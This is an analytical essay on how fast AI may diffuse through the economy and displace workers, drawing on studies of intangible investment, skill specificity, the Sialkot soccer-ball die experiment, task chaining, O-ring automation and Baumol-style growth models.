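The transition is slow only if people have built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology. When the simulated economy starts out growing at 3.5% a year, old technologies fall from 97% of output to 1% within 30 years, because designs had been changing too quickly for anyone to learn much about any one of them. Computers would have spread as slowly as electricity only if more than half the workforce had been in organisations whose practices were over sixty years old. By the same logic, AI should transform software companies, which change their methods every few years, sooner than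 organisations that have refined the same procedures for decades.

These results depend heavily on plant size being a good measure of learning. Plants may also grow because they win customers or get cheaper credit. In that case the seven-to-one ratio overstates learning, and the transition should take less than 50 years.

### A coming boom or a failed technology

We would expect low measured productivity early in a successful transition, but also if firms were wasting their money. Suppose the intangible capital in the ten-year example turns out to be worthless, and firms give up after year 4. Measured TFP growth is then close to zero for four years, compared with 0.0% to 0.6% if the technology works, a difference that would be hard to see in real data. In year 5, staff go back to their ordinary work and measured growth jumps to 5%, far more than in the successful case, before returning to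 1%.

A burst of growth is therefore poor evidence that the investment has paid off, and economists who believe AI's upswing has begun need to rule out a rebound from failed investment. The level of productivity is more informative, because it only returns to its old trend after the failure, whereas in the successful case it passes that trend in year 8 and the gap keeps growing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this problem by arguing that investors should notice if intangible assets are worthless. Under the test they propose, a technology does not count as a general-purpose technology at a given time if investment in it does not generate significant intangible assets. Their method can also give a negative result, as it did for R&D, so it cannot explain away every disappointing statistic.

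But share prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong for years. The method assumes they are right on average. It also assumes perfect competition, so it counts any value a software company gets from having few rivals as intangible capital. The paper claims only that hidden assets and high valuations go together, not that the assets cause the valuations. It also repeats the calculation with less than $10 of market value per dollar of software. At $2, each visible dollar comes with $1 of hidden assets instead of $9, and the gap in TFP is much smaller but still growing.

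The J-curve would be a poor explanation of AI's weak effect on productivity so far if spending on reorganisation levelled off and productivity still failed to overtake its old trend within the life of the assets that spending created. The explanation would also be doubtful if companies that had finished reorganising around AI did no better than similar companies that had not, or if investors came to value heavy users of AI at no more than their visible assets. If measured productivity rises sharply while hidden investment is still accelerating, the cause must be something other than returns on earlier investment, possibly faster technical progress.

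A J-curve can also hide only a limited amount of growth. While the intangible stock is small, uncounted investment must rise by about 1% of GDP every year to keep measured growth one point below true growth. Hiding a fraction of a point for a decade is feasible, but hiding ten points for three years would mean diverting about 30% of GDP into uncounted work, so explosive growth could not stay out of the figures for long.

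## How skills and institutions slow the adjustment

A company that wants to reorganise around AI needs workers with suitable skills, employees who cooperate with the change, and often permission from a regulator or insurer to let a machine do the work. The company doesn't control these things, and lacking any one of them can delay the adjustment for years after the technology works and funding is available.

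### Waiting for the next generation

In the early 1900s, electricity and assembly lines raised US demand for manufacturing workers, and people soon moved into manufacturing jobs. After 1980, people moved into computing-intensive occupations much more slowly. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, attribute the difference largely to skill specificity, which is how much the skills a technology requires differ from those used in the rest of the economy.

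In their model, a new technology improves one kind of work and leaves another as it was. People choose their skills once, when they start working, based on the wages they expect over their careers. They can later switch to the other kind of work, but only with the skills they already have. Each year a small share of workers leaves and a new generation takes their place, so the workforce always contains several generations that chose their skills at different times. Employment in the improved kind of work depends on one equation for employers and one for each generation of workers:

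demand: x = D − θω

supply: x = ηω + ψq

In this model, x is the change in employment in the improved work relative to the other kind, and ω (omega) is the change in its relative wage, both in per cent. D is the rise in employers' demand at unchanged wages, and θ (theta) is how strongly a higher wage reduces that demand. The variable q is the sum of the relative wage changes a generation expects when it enters the workforce, with later years counting for less. It is zero for people who were already working when the innovation arrived, because they chose their skills without knowing about it. ψ (psi) is how strongly entrants respond to q.

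Skill specificity enters through η (eta), which measures how readily people switch with the skills they have. The more specific the skills, the lower η is. Suppose D is 30. With the paper's values for the other parameters, including an average career of 36 years, the equations give these changes in per cent:

| Years after the innovation | Employment if nobody can switch (η = 0) | Wage if nobody can switch | Employment if switching is fairly easy (η = 3) | Wage if switching is fairly easy |
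|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 5.7 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 3.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 24.5 | 1.8 | 25.2 | 1.6 |

If nobody can switch, the wage must rise by 10% before employers stop looking for more people. The high wage attracts entrants, and as they replace older workers, employment grows and the wage comes back down. If switching is fairly easy, older workers immediately provide more than half of the eventual increase in employment, and entrants have less reason to specialise.

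In both cases, employment grows fastest at the beginning and then slows, so neither produces an S-curve. Adão and colleagues note that adding another delay, such as gradual learning inside firms, could produce a slow start. So skill specificity can explain why a transition takes decades, but it doesn't by itself explain why one would speed up halfway through.

### Wages first, employment later

Adão and colleagues used US census data on men aged 16 to 64. They measured each occupation's exposure by how many of its workers were in manufacturing in 1900 and, for the period after 1980, by how much its industries spent on computing and communications. After 1900, employment grew quickly in the more exposed occupations, while manufacturing wages rose little relative to other wages. After 1980, relative wages in the more exposed occupations rose within a decade, but relative employment did not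 increase until after 2000. The total shift in employment over 40 years was about half as large as in the period after 1900.

Wages that rise decades before employment suggest that employers wanted more people to work with computers and could not find them. If the slow spread of computers alone had caused the delay, demand for these workers would have grown slowly too, and wages and employment would have risen late together.

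The employment response also varied with age. In the early 1900s, it was only 21% larger among men under 30 than among older men. In the computing era it was 124% larger, and the response of older men was too small to distinguish from zero. In German data, older and younger people in equally exposed occupations used computers and the internet to a similar degree, and in the US their wages rose by similar amounts. These findings count against one explanation that Adão and colleagues considered, that computers simply suit the young.

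They also compared the mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks in different occupations. Computing-intensive work differed more from other jobs than manufacturing work had. In the computing era, wages rose more in the occupations whose tasks differed most from the rest of the economy, and employment in those occupations grew little, which fits the model.

The evidence for the size of the effect is weaker. To reproduce both episodes, Adão and colleagues set η to zero for computing and made it practically infinite for manufacturing. The difference in tasks supports a higher η for manufacturing, but they acknowledge that it may not explain the whole difference in η. They had no detailed data on tasks in 1900, so they used later data and assumed that the ranking of occupations had stayed much the same.

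### Which case AI resembles

AI might resemble either episode. *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2025) suggests that language models may be fairly easy to use with existing skills, which would make the transition faster than it was with computers. More advanced uses may need skills that few people have, and then the transition could again depend on young people.

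There are good reasons to believe the first possibility. In 1985, a bookkeeper who wanted a computer to do something new had to learn to program or find a programmer, whereas today she can describe the task in plain English. AI can also lower the skill that the task itself requires, for example by explaining an unfamiliar regulation or checking a beginner's work. In the model, both changes would raise η, and mid-career workers could move sooner.

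But that only helps people whose jobs still exist. If AI takes over bookkeeping altogether, how hard it is for a bookkeeper to change jobs depends on how far their skills are from those used in work that still needs people, perhaps nursing or repairing electrical equipment. AI could be very easy to use and still leave the workers it displaces with a lot to learn.

Young entrants may also do less to speed the adjustment this time. In the model, the innovation happens once, and entrants can plan a whole career around it. If AI keeps changing which skills pay, entrants have less reason to commit to any one skill. And if companies use AI instead of hiring beginners, fewer young people will get the experience they need.

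The skills in short supply may change as AI spreads. *From Mainframes to Machine Learning* (Agrawal, Kim and Tambe, 2026) matched job postings with workers' résumés to compare the skills firms wanted with those people had. For digital technologies, the gap was large when firms first adopted them, shrank as firms and workers adjusted, and grew again once the technology was old and fewer people knew how to maintain it. Firms were short of managers and coordinators as well as technical experts. Being able to instruct AI in plain English may greatly ease the technical shortage, but someone still has to reassign the work when software takes over half of a department's tasks.

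### When employees lose from a better method

In 2012, a research team gave soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, a new metal die for cutting pentagons out of artificial leather, and hardly any of them used it. The die fit more pentagons onto each sheet, which lowered total costs by about 1% in an industry with average profit margins of 8%. It required almost no other changes to production. The team had expected the die to spread quickly and had planned to study how firms learned about it from one another (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2014, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*).

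The researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, its $300 value in cash to 18, and nothing to 79. After 15 months, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. Only one other firm had done so, but it was among the largest in the city and had bought 32 of the dies.

When Atkin and colleagues asked owners why they weren't using the die, the most common answer was that their cutters didn't want to use it. More than 90% of the firms paid workers by the piece. Cutters would have worked more slowly and earned less while learning to use the new die, and the savings on material went to the owner. Some workers apparently told owners that the die did not work. The large firm that had bought so many dies paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus.

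The team then ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. At a random half of these firms, it offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wages ($150 and $120) if they could show the owner that they had mastered the new die. The other firms got only a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Five of these adopted it in the bonus group, and none did in the other group. If the bonuses had made no difference, the chance that all five adopters would be in the bonus group is about 2%.

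The bonuses cost $270 per firm, less than the $493 a typical firm saved each month by using the die. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either hadn't thought of changing how they paid workers or expected it to be more trouble than it was worth. The experiment does not show which.

This was a small experiment in one industry, but the same problem may well be worse with AI. The people who know best whether AI can do a job are often those doing it, and they may lose the job entirely, whereas the cutters risked only some weeks of lower pay. A one-off bonus of a month's wages would not make up for losing a job. Adoption would also spread between firms more slowly than in the simple model if employees of the early adopters have reasons to report that the technology disappoints.

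### Rules, liability and the case for decades

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the best-known case that such obstacles will keep the effects of AI gradual. AI labs first develop a capability. Companies then have to turn it into products, users have to learn to work with them, and organisations, laws and professional norms have to change. Each stage limits how fast AI can have an effect. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that even AI that improved itself would not escape these limits, because most of them are outside the technology.

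Malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all limit the use of AI in medicine. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their guide to AI as Normal Technology, most doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are widely known.

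Liability can stop a hospital from using a system that is already better than its staff. Suppose AI could read scans without a radiologist and save $20 a scan. It misses a tumour once in 1,000 scans, which is less often than the radiologist, but the hospital's insurance covers only mistakes by doctors. If each miss by the AI costs the hospital $50,000 on average, the liability is $50 a scan, and the hospital keeps the radiologist. At one miss in 5,000 scans, the liability falls to $10 a scan and the hospital switches. Liability works much like the size thresholds for the mechanical reaper. Hospitals keep their radiologists while the AI improves, until it is good enough for many hospitals to switch at about the same time. A change in the law or in insurance could also make many hospitals switch overnight.

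Better AI does not shorten approval procedures. If regulators want to know how patients are doing after two years, the study takes two years. At the pace Faisal reported, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, by the time a system has spent a year in approval, the newest models can do tasks about ten times as long as they could when the review began.

But a fixed delay only postpones progress, without making it gradual. If every system takes one year to approve, the approved systems improve as fast as the newest ones, just a year later. Progress would be gradual only if the delays got longer as AI took on more important work, or if each new use had to be negotiated separately and slowly. I find this plausible for medicine, aviation and the courts, and less so for marketing or software, where a company can usually change its methods without anyone's permission.

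Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but those people may not use it for much. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. When GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically, use of thinking models rose sharply. This example supports both sides, because people were slow to change their habits, but a single change to the product then meant they didn't have to.

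### Getting around the old organisations

Critics of this view accept much of it as a description of the first years. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a gradual start doesn't mean AI will behave like past technologies later. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superhuman AI in relative isolation. In their account, developers need feedback from real users at every step, so slow adoption also slows the technology. In *AI 2027*, most of the progress happens inside the lab, and the outside world gets the results all at once.

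AI could also do some of the work needed to fit it into organisations. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the farm-equipment maker John Deere to help them use its models. Much of this work is writing software, documenting procedures and preparing training material, which AI agents increasingly do. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $917 in computing fees. Kapoor and Narayanan criticised the report's lack of detail and noted that the instructions ran to thousands of lines, but they consider the project further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

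In Sialkot, the die was free and came with a demonstration, so cheaper integration would not have been enough. If the owners hadn't thought of paying their workers differently, good advice, which AI can give, might have solved the problem. If they had thought of it but didn't want the trouble, they would have needed a stronger reason to act.

Competition can force slow-moving institutions to change faster. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that such institutions will prevent a growth explosion. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's account of how new firms replace old ones. For example, a new insurer that starts out with AI has no claims department to reorganise and no employees whose jobs are at risk. If it had 1% of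 the market and doubled that share every year, it would have 4% after two years and 32% after five. Its older competitors might then have to change quickly or close.

Something similar had been happening to Sialkot, but more slowly. Pakistan's share of US soccer-ball imports fell from 71% in 1996 to 17% in 2012, while China's rose from 19% to 71%. Chinese factories had taken over the market for cheap machine-stitched balls and were making the new moulded balls for World Cups. Even under that pressure, 30 of the 35 firms that received the free die had not adopted it 15 months later.

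New firms have to obey the same laws as old ones. A hospital founded this year needs the same approvals for its medical devices as one founded a century ago, and patients can sue it just as easily. Constructing the building, hiring nurses and earning patients' trust may also take years. I therefore expect new firms to speed up the transition most where the main obstacle is an organisation's habits, and much less where it is a rule that applies to everyone.

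### When adoption outruns adjustment

If companies do get around these obstacles, workers may be unable to keep up. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares two economies that end up automating the same amount of work, but at different speeds. Adoption follows a logistic curve in both, rising from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years in one and 4.4 years in the other.

Displaced workers join a queue for retraining, which stands for everything they need to find new work, including courses, certificates and advice. The number who get through it each year is

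M = Z(1 − e^(−rU/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue, Z the most the system can handle in a year, and r the rate at which people would finish if there were no crowding. Levy Yeyati sets r at 1.26 a year, or about nine and a half months per person, and Z at 2.6% of the workforce.

If 2% of the workforce is in the queue, the formula gives 1.6% of the workforce finding new work each year, and the average wait is about 15 months. If 10% is in the queue, 2.6% finds new work each year and the average wait is almost four years. The queue is five times as long, but only 1.6 times as many people find new work each year.

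While they wait, workers occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for instance by retiring or claiming disability benefits. They take it if it is worth more to them than staying in the queue. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because the wait is longer and the people who get through enter the remaining occupations at about the same time, which holds down wages there.

In the model, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good in the slower transition and 26% in the faster one. Since 31.5% of the workforce is displaced in total, those shares amount to 2.5% and 8.2% of all workers. The unemployment rate could stay low despite these exits, because people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. If job losses also bunch in recessions, a long queue of displaced workers could form even when adoption is slow on average.

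Faster adoption brings the benefits of AI forward, and these may outweigh the losses it causes. Levy Yeyati calculates that for the faster transition to break even, full adoption would have to raise productivity 12.0% above its initial level if only market output counts. The threshold falls to 7.2% if the free time of those who stop working also counts, valued at 58% of what they would have earned. He compares these thresholds with outside estimates of AI's productivity gains of 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest estimate exceeds 7.2%, and none reaches 12.0%.

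Companies have little reason to take the queue into account when they automate, because they don't bear the losses that crowding causes. In the slower transition, a worker who loses a job at the peak costs other people in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, because they have to wait longer or give up. If the worker loses the job five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. Delaying automation would sometimes be better overall, but an employer may still automate at the peak.

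The model is more convincing about the direction of these effects than about their size. Levy Yeyati takes the 8% as an input from a January 2024 survey of displaced workers. The survey recorded each person's status only once, so it cannot show who left the labour force permanently. Nobody has measured the retraining system's capacity either, and he sets it equal to the peak number of workers displaced per year in the slower transition. With half that capacity, the share leaving the labour force rises from 24% to 45% instead of from 8% to 26%. With double the capacity, the productivity gain needed to break even falls from 7.2% to 3.4%.

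The result also depends on what share of tasks AI eventually automates. The main calculation assumes 35%. The break-even gain is 3.8% if the share is 25%, and 9.9% if it is 45%. The rate r comes from people in a federal training programme, who may not be typical, and most people who lose a job find another without formal training. The model leaves out new jobs that might appear as AI makes other goods cheaper or people richer, which would make the transition easier. It also gives displaced workers no extra weight when adding up gains and losses, even though they bear most of the cost.

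Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that automation can be too fast even without a crowded retraining system. In their model, displaced workers take time to find new work and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Suppose that automating a job this year instead of next year earns a company $10,000 and costs the worker $8,000 in wages. The company would gain $2,000 more than the worker would lose. But if she is so short of money this year that she would repay $12,000 later to have the $8,000 now, she would also be willing to pay the company $11,000 later to wait, and both would be better off. The deal doesn't happen because nobody will lend her the money, and the company has no reason to consider how badly she needs it.

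Beraja and Zorzi conclude that a government would want to slow automation to improve efficiency, even if it did not care about inequality. When they fit their model to data, the best speed is considerably lower than the one companies choose, and slowing to it improves welfare by 4%. Generous social insurance reduces the need to borrow, but in their calculations slowing automation still brings important gains.

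## Why steady improvement can replace workers suddenly

In Levy Yeyati's model, the harm to workers depends on how fast companies automate, which can be very different from how fast AI improves. A company that needs a person for even a small part of a job may keep that person while AI takes over the rest, then let them go after one more modest improvement in AI.

### The last fifth of a job

Suppose a fifth of the time a job takes must stay with a person. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the job gets done at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If h is the share of the original time that stays human, and AI does the rest s times as fast as a person, then

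speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| AI's speed on its part of the job | Speed-up if 20% stays human | Speed-up if 10% stays human | Speed-up if nothing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 9.9 | 1,000 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed makes the job only 4% faster if a fifth of it stays human. Removing that fifth then makes it 200 times faster. (Growth models apply the same reasoning to whole economies.)

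Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm, use Amdahl's law to estimate how far automation can go in different sectors. They put the limit at about 12% of construction, 68% of information, technology and finance, and 75% of customer service. If those are shares of working time, the largest speed-ups are about 1.1, 3.1 and 4 times. They also argue that better AI will not raise these limits, because the remaining work is physical, regulated or based on relationships. But if the limit in customer service rose from 75% to 95%, the largest speed-up would rise from 4 times to 20 times. And some of the work they treat as permanently human, such as taking liability for a radiology diagnosis, requires a person because of rules that could change.

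Amdahl's law alone doesn't make job losses sudden, because if a company's sales stay the same, each further tenth of the work it gives to AI saves the same number of hours. But job losses can be sudden if customers buy much more when the price falls. Suppose the price is proportional to the human hours in each unit, and each halving of the price triples sales. The company then needs 50% more human hours than at the start when AI does half the work, 125% more when AI does three-quarters, and none when AI does everything. If each halving raised sales by only 50%, human hours would fall from the beginning.

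Companies may also have the strongest reason to automate a job's last task. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes a $10 million system that automates one task. The company still needs the worker if the job has 19 other tasks, but it saves the whole salary if that task was the only one left. The last task matters less where many people do the same job, since a company with 1,000 clerks can cut 50 after automating a twentieth of their work. But a truck needs a driver until it can make the whole trip without one, and driving is most of the job. Imas therefore worries more about truckers than about management consultants, even though AI can already help with more of a consultant's tasks.

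### Steps that pay only together

A person who uses AI for one step of a job has to explain what is needed and check the result, which can take longer than doing the step by hand. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a fixed sequence of steps. The company can give AI several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have a person check only the final result. If the result is wrong, AI attempts the whole chain again. The expected human time for a chain is

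time per check / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the chance that AI gets that step right.

For example, suppose a job has five steps that each take a person 10 minutes, and instructing AI and checking its result takes 15 minutes, however many steps it does. Using AI for a single step never saves time, because a person can do the step in 10 minutes. If AI gets each step right 80% of the time, it gets all five right in about a third of its attempts. The worker then needs about three attempts on average to get a correct result, which takes about 46 minutes, compared with 50 without AI.

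| AI's success rate on each step | Best arrangement | Human minutes per job |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | All five steps by hand | 50.0 |
| 70% | All five steps by hand | 50.0 |
| 78% | All five steps by hand | 50.0 |
| 80% | AI does all five | 45.8 |
| 90% | AI does all five | 25.4 |
| 95% | AI does all five | 19.4 |
| 99% | AI does all five | 15.8 |

Raising the AI's reliability from 60% to 78% makes no difference to the company. Between 78% and 80%, the worker goes from doing every step to only checking the AI's work. Costs barely change at that point because the old and new arrangements are about equally expensive. Most of the saving comes later, as AI gets more reliable. So a worker's tasks can change almost at once, even though productivity rises over a longer period.

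Chains can also include steps that people do better. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI succeeds only 30% of the time on the middle step of three, and a person could do that step in less time. If people did every step that took them less time, the job would take 35.4 units of time. With AI doing all three steps and a person checking once, it takes 15.6, because the time-consuming first step can then join the chain. A difficult step can also stop a company from using AI at all. Another example has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, it is best to do everything by hand, but if the two easier steps are next to each other, AI should do both. Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, makes a similar comparison between teaching and tutoring in Burnham, *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*. Teachers can prepare much of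 their material in advance, whereas tutors constantly go back and forth with a student, which leaves fewer steps for AI to do in a row.

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues matched the tasks in a US database of occupations with records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. The database doesn't list tasks in order, so they had a language model order them. They also used 525 groups of business activities that practitioners had listed in order. In both sources, the tasks people used AI for were next to each other more often than in random orderings. In comparisons of similar occupations or similar tasks, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task immediately before or after it was too. AI use two tasks away made no detectable difference.

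The model also predicts less AI use where the tasks that suit AI are scattered. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern in the business processes but could not detect it in the occupations, perhaps because the language model's ordering of the tasks was less accurate. These results are correlations, and neighbouring tasks may simply resemble each other in ways the comparisons miss. Runs of AI tasks within an occupation averaged only 1.45 tasks, so long chains were still rare. The data cover a single point in time, so they support the idea that neighbouring steps matter but don't show any company switching suddenly.

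### Workers who become more valuable first

In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the seal. In this theory, the quality of a product depends on every task going well. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI. In its model, output depends on the qualities of the tasks multiplied together, and a worker whose job AI has partly automated can spend more time on the remaining tasks.

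If a worker with h hours divides them equally among n tasks, and each hour adds a to a task's quality, Imas writes output as (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines take over k tasks and do them at quality θ (theta), output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker initially does five tasks, each at quality 1. If a machine takes over one of them, the worker has 25% more time for each of the other four. Output then rises as long as the machine's quality is above 0.41, so even a machine less than half as good as the worker can raise output.

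In the table below, machines cost nothing, and the company always chooses the best division of tasks. The last column shows how much output would fall if the worker left.

| Quality of machines | Tasks left to the worker | Output with the worker | Output of machines alone | Worker's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
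| 2 | 1 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 405 | 243 | 162 |
| 4 | 1 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 5 | 0 or 1 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 0 |

If machines improve by 25% a year, they take about six years to get from quality 1 to quality 4, and the worker's contribution rises the whole time. A year later, the worker contributes nothing. Someone in this job would have little reason to expect to be replaced, because AI had made them more valuable every year until then.

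The size of these numbers is unrealistic because it depends on the assumptions that a worker given five times as long does a task five times as well, and that the price stays the same however much the company produces. If extra time couldn't raise quality above 2, machines would catch up much sooner, but the worker's contribution would still fall from its peak to zero in only a little over a year.

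Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) takes Gans and Goldfarb's paper as a reason to think that workers' share of income is unlikely to collapse. That follows only if people keep at least one essential task. Their paper finds that pay can rise under partial automation, but in the example above, partial automation comes right before complete replacement. Pay could also stop rising before workers are replaced. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that once full automation becomes credible, a company has a better alternative to its workers, which makes the effect on wages harder to predict.

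Even partial automation doesn't always raise pay. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment rose 175%. Accounting work became more specialised, and inventory work became open to more people. The O-ring model fits the accounting clerks' wages, but it doesn't account for automation making a job easier to enter.

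### Why job losses may bunch in recessions

A company that could replace some of its workers may wait until the disruption would cost less. Suppose reorganising a department would save $10 million in the long run but disrupt sales for six months. In a boom, the lost sales might cost $12 million. In a recession, with fewer customers to lose, they might cost $5 million, and the company might be planning layoffs anyway. A recession could therefore lead companies to do several years' worth of automation in one year.

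*Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for this. It covers routine occupations in the US, such as clerical and factory work, where computers and machines can follow fixed procedures. Essentially all of the job losses in these occupations happened during downturns, and the jobs didn't come back afterwards. Jaimovich and Siu argue that this explains why total employment recovered slowly after recent recessions.

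The timing of routine job losses in the US may have other explanations. Foote and Ryan (2015), in *Labor-Market Polarization over the Business Cycle*, found that middle-skill jobs had long been more sensitive to recessions than other jobs, partly because volatile industries employ many middle-skill workers. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that employment in rich countries outside the US did not recover more slowly after recent recessions, even in industries with many routine tasks. If technology had caused the jobless recoveries in the US, these countries should have had them too, because they were also losing middle-skill jobs. The timing of the US losses is therefore better established than their cause.

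Verschuere and Cameron also expect that a recession could bring job losses from AI forward without changing the eventual total. In Levy Yeyati's model, these earlier losses would still lengthen the queue for retraining.

### Whether the total changes suddenly too

A sudden change in one task may hardly be noticeable in a whole job, let alone in the economy. In *Horses*, Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, writes that he and other early employees used to answer about 4,000 questions a month from new colleagues. Six months after Claude began answering some of them, Jones was getting 80% fewer questions. But answering questions was only part of his job, and he still had the rest to do.

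Jobs also differ in how good AI must be to replace the people who do them. Suppose the dates when companies automate these jobs follow a bell curve. The share they automate in the peak year is roughly 0.4 divided by the standard deviation in years, which is about 4% if the standard deviation is ten years and about 20% if it is two. Each replacement could be instantaneous in both cases, but only the second would look sudden in national statistics.

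The spread of the dates depends partly on how fast AI improves. Suppose the most demanding job requires AI to handle tasks 1,000 times as long as the least demanding job does. That is about ten doublings of the time horizon. At one doubling a year, AI would take ten years to get from the easiest job to the hardest. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take three years. But differences in company size and regulation would spread out the dates even if AI became capable of every job on the same day, and better AI does less to reduce those differences.

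Demirer and colleagues show how such differences can make the total smooth. In their model, each company uses labour and AI in fixed proportions and can't gradually replace one with the other. But companies differ in how well they can use AI, so more of them find it worthwhile as it gets cheaper. Under some further assumptions, the economy as a whole behaves as if it were gradually substituting one kind of labour for another.

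The total could still change abruptly if one model became good enough for many jobs at about the same time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI's abilities spread across tasks by having 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. People with experience in each kind judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits. The success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks that took people ten times as long, whereas it would drop steeply at some point if AI mastered shorter tasks before longer ones. From mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025, success on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to over 70%, with similar gains for shorter and longer ones.

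METR's software tasks showed a much steeper drop. Mertens and colleagues suggest this is because software tasks tend to have clearer right and wrong answers. In their own data, computing and mathematical work had nearly the same gentle slope as other work, so the steeper drop may come from the kind of test rather than the occupation.

Gradual progress on separate tasks can still change jobs suddenly. If AI has a 60% chance of getting each of five tasks right, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right 8% of the time. At 70%, that rises to 17%. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% for most of their tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace. At those rates, AI would get all five right 53% to 86% of the time. Because AI is improving at many kinds of work at once, using it for whole sequences of tasks could become worthwhile in many occupations within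 a few years of each other. The projection may be too optimistic for real jobs, because the models received all the information they needed in the prompt and did not have to find files or talk to anyone.

Leicht's *AI & Jobs* divides automation into two phases. At first, AI is better than people only in some areas, and workers can move to tasks or industries where it isn't. In the second phase, AI can do whole jobs without help, and in so many areas that workers have too few others to move to. Leicht guesses that the second phase will start perhaps five years after the first, because AI is hard to train for work with no clear measure of success and politicians will protect some jobs. Employment could remain stable through the first phase and give little warning of the second.

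A shortage of people who can build AI could also slow the change. In Jackson and Kanik (2026), *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, companies begin replacing workers when AI reaches one level of productivity and finish when it reaches a higher one. The gap between these levels depends on how much building AI relies on specialists whom AI cannot replace. Suppose that, in the rest of the economy, replaceable workers account for 40% of costs and these specialists for 20%. If specialists also account for half the cost of building AI, its productivity must double between the first replacement and the last. If they account for a tenth, it must rise by only 3%. If building AI requires no specialists, the two levels are the same and companies replace all the replaceable workers at once. Using AI to build better AI could therefore make the change more abrupt, even if it didn't speed up AI progress.

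## Growth models in which the last human tasks hold back output

A truck needs a driver until software can make the whole trip. Similarly, if an economy has essential tasks that only people can do, those tasks limit its total output, however cheap everything else becomes. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) built this idea into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treat AI as the latest form of automation, after looms, steam engines and computers, and argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

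The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol. Performing a string quartet takes as many hours of work as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen enormously. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. It matters for growth because the goods with the fastest productivity gains also become cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. Further progress in making those goods then adds less to total output.

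### An economy of essential tasks

In the task model, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁ to Yₙ:

Y = (a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + aₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights a₁ to aₙ reflect how important each task is. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as its output grows without limit, and total output stays finite. Economists call a task a weak link if its low output holds back the total. Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

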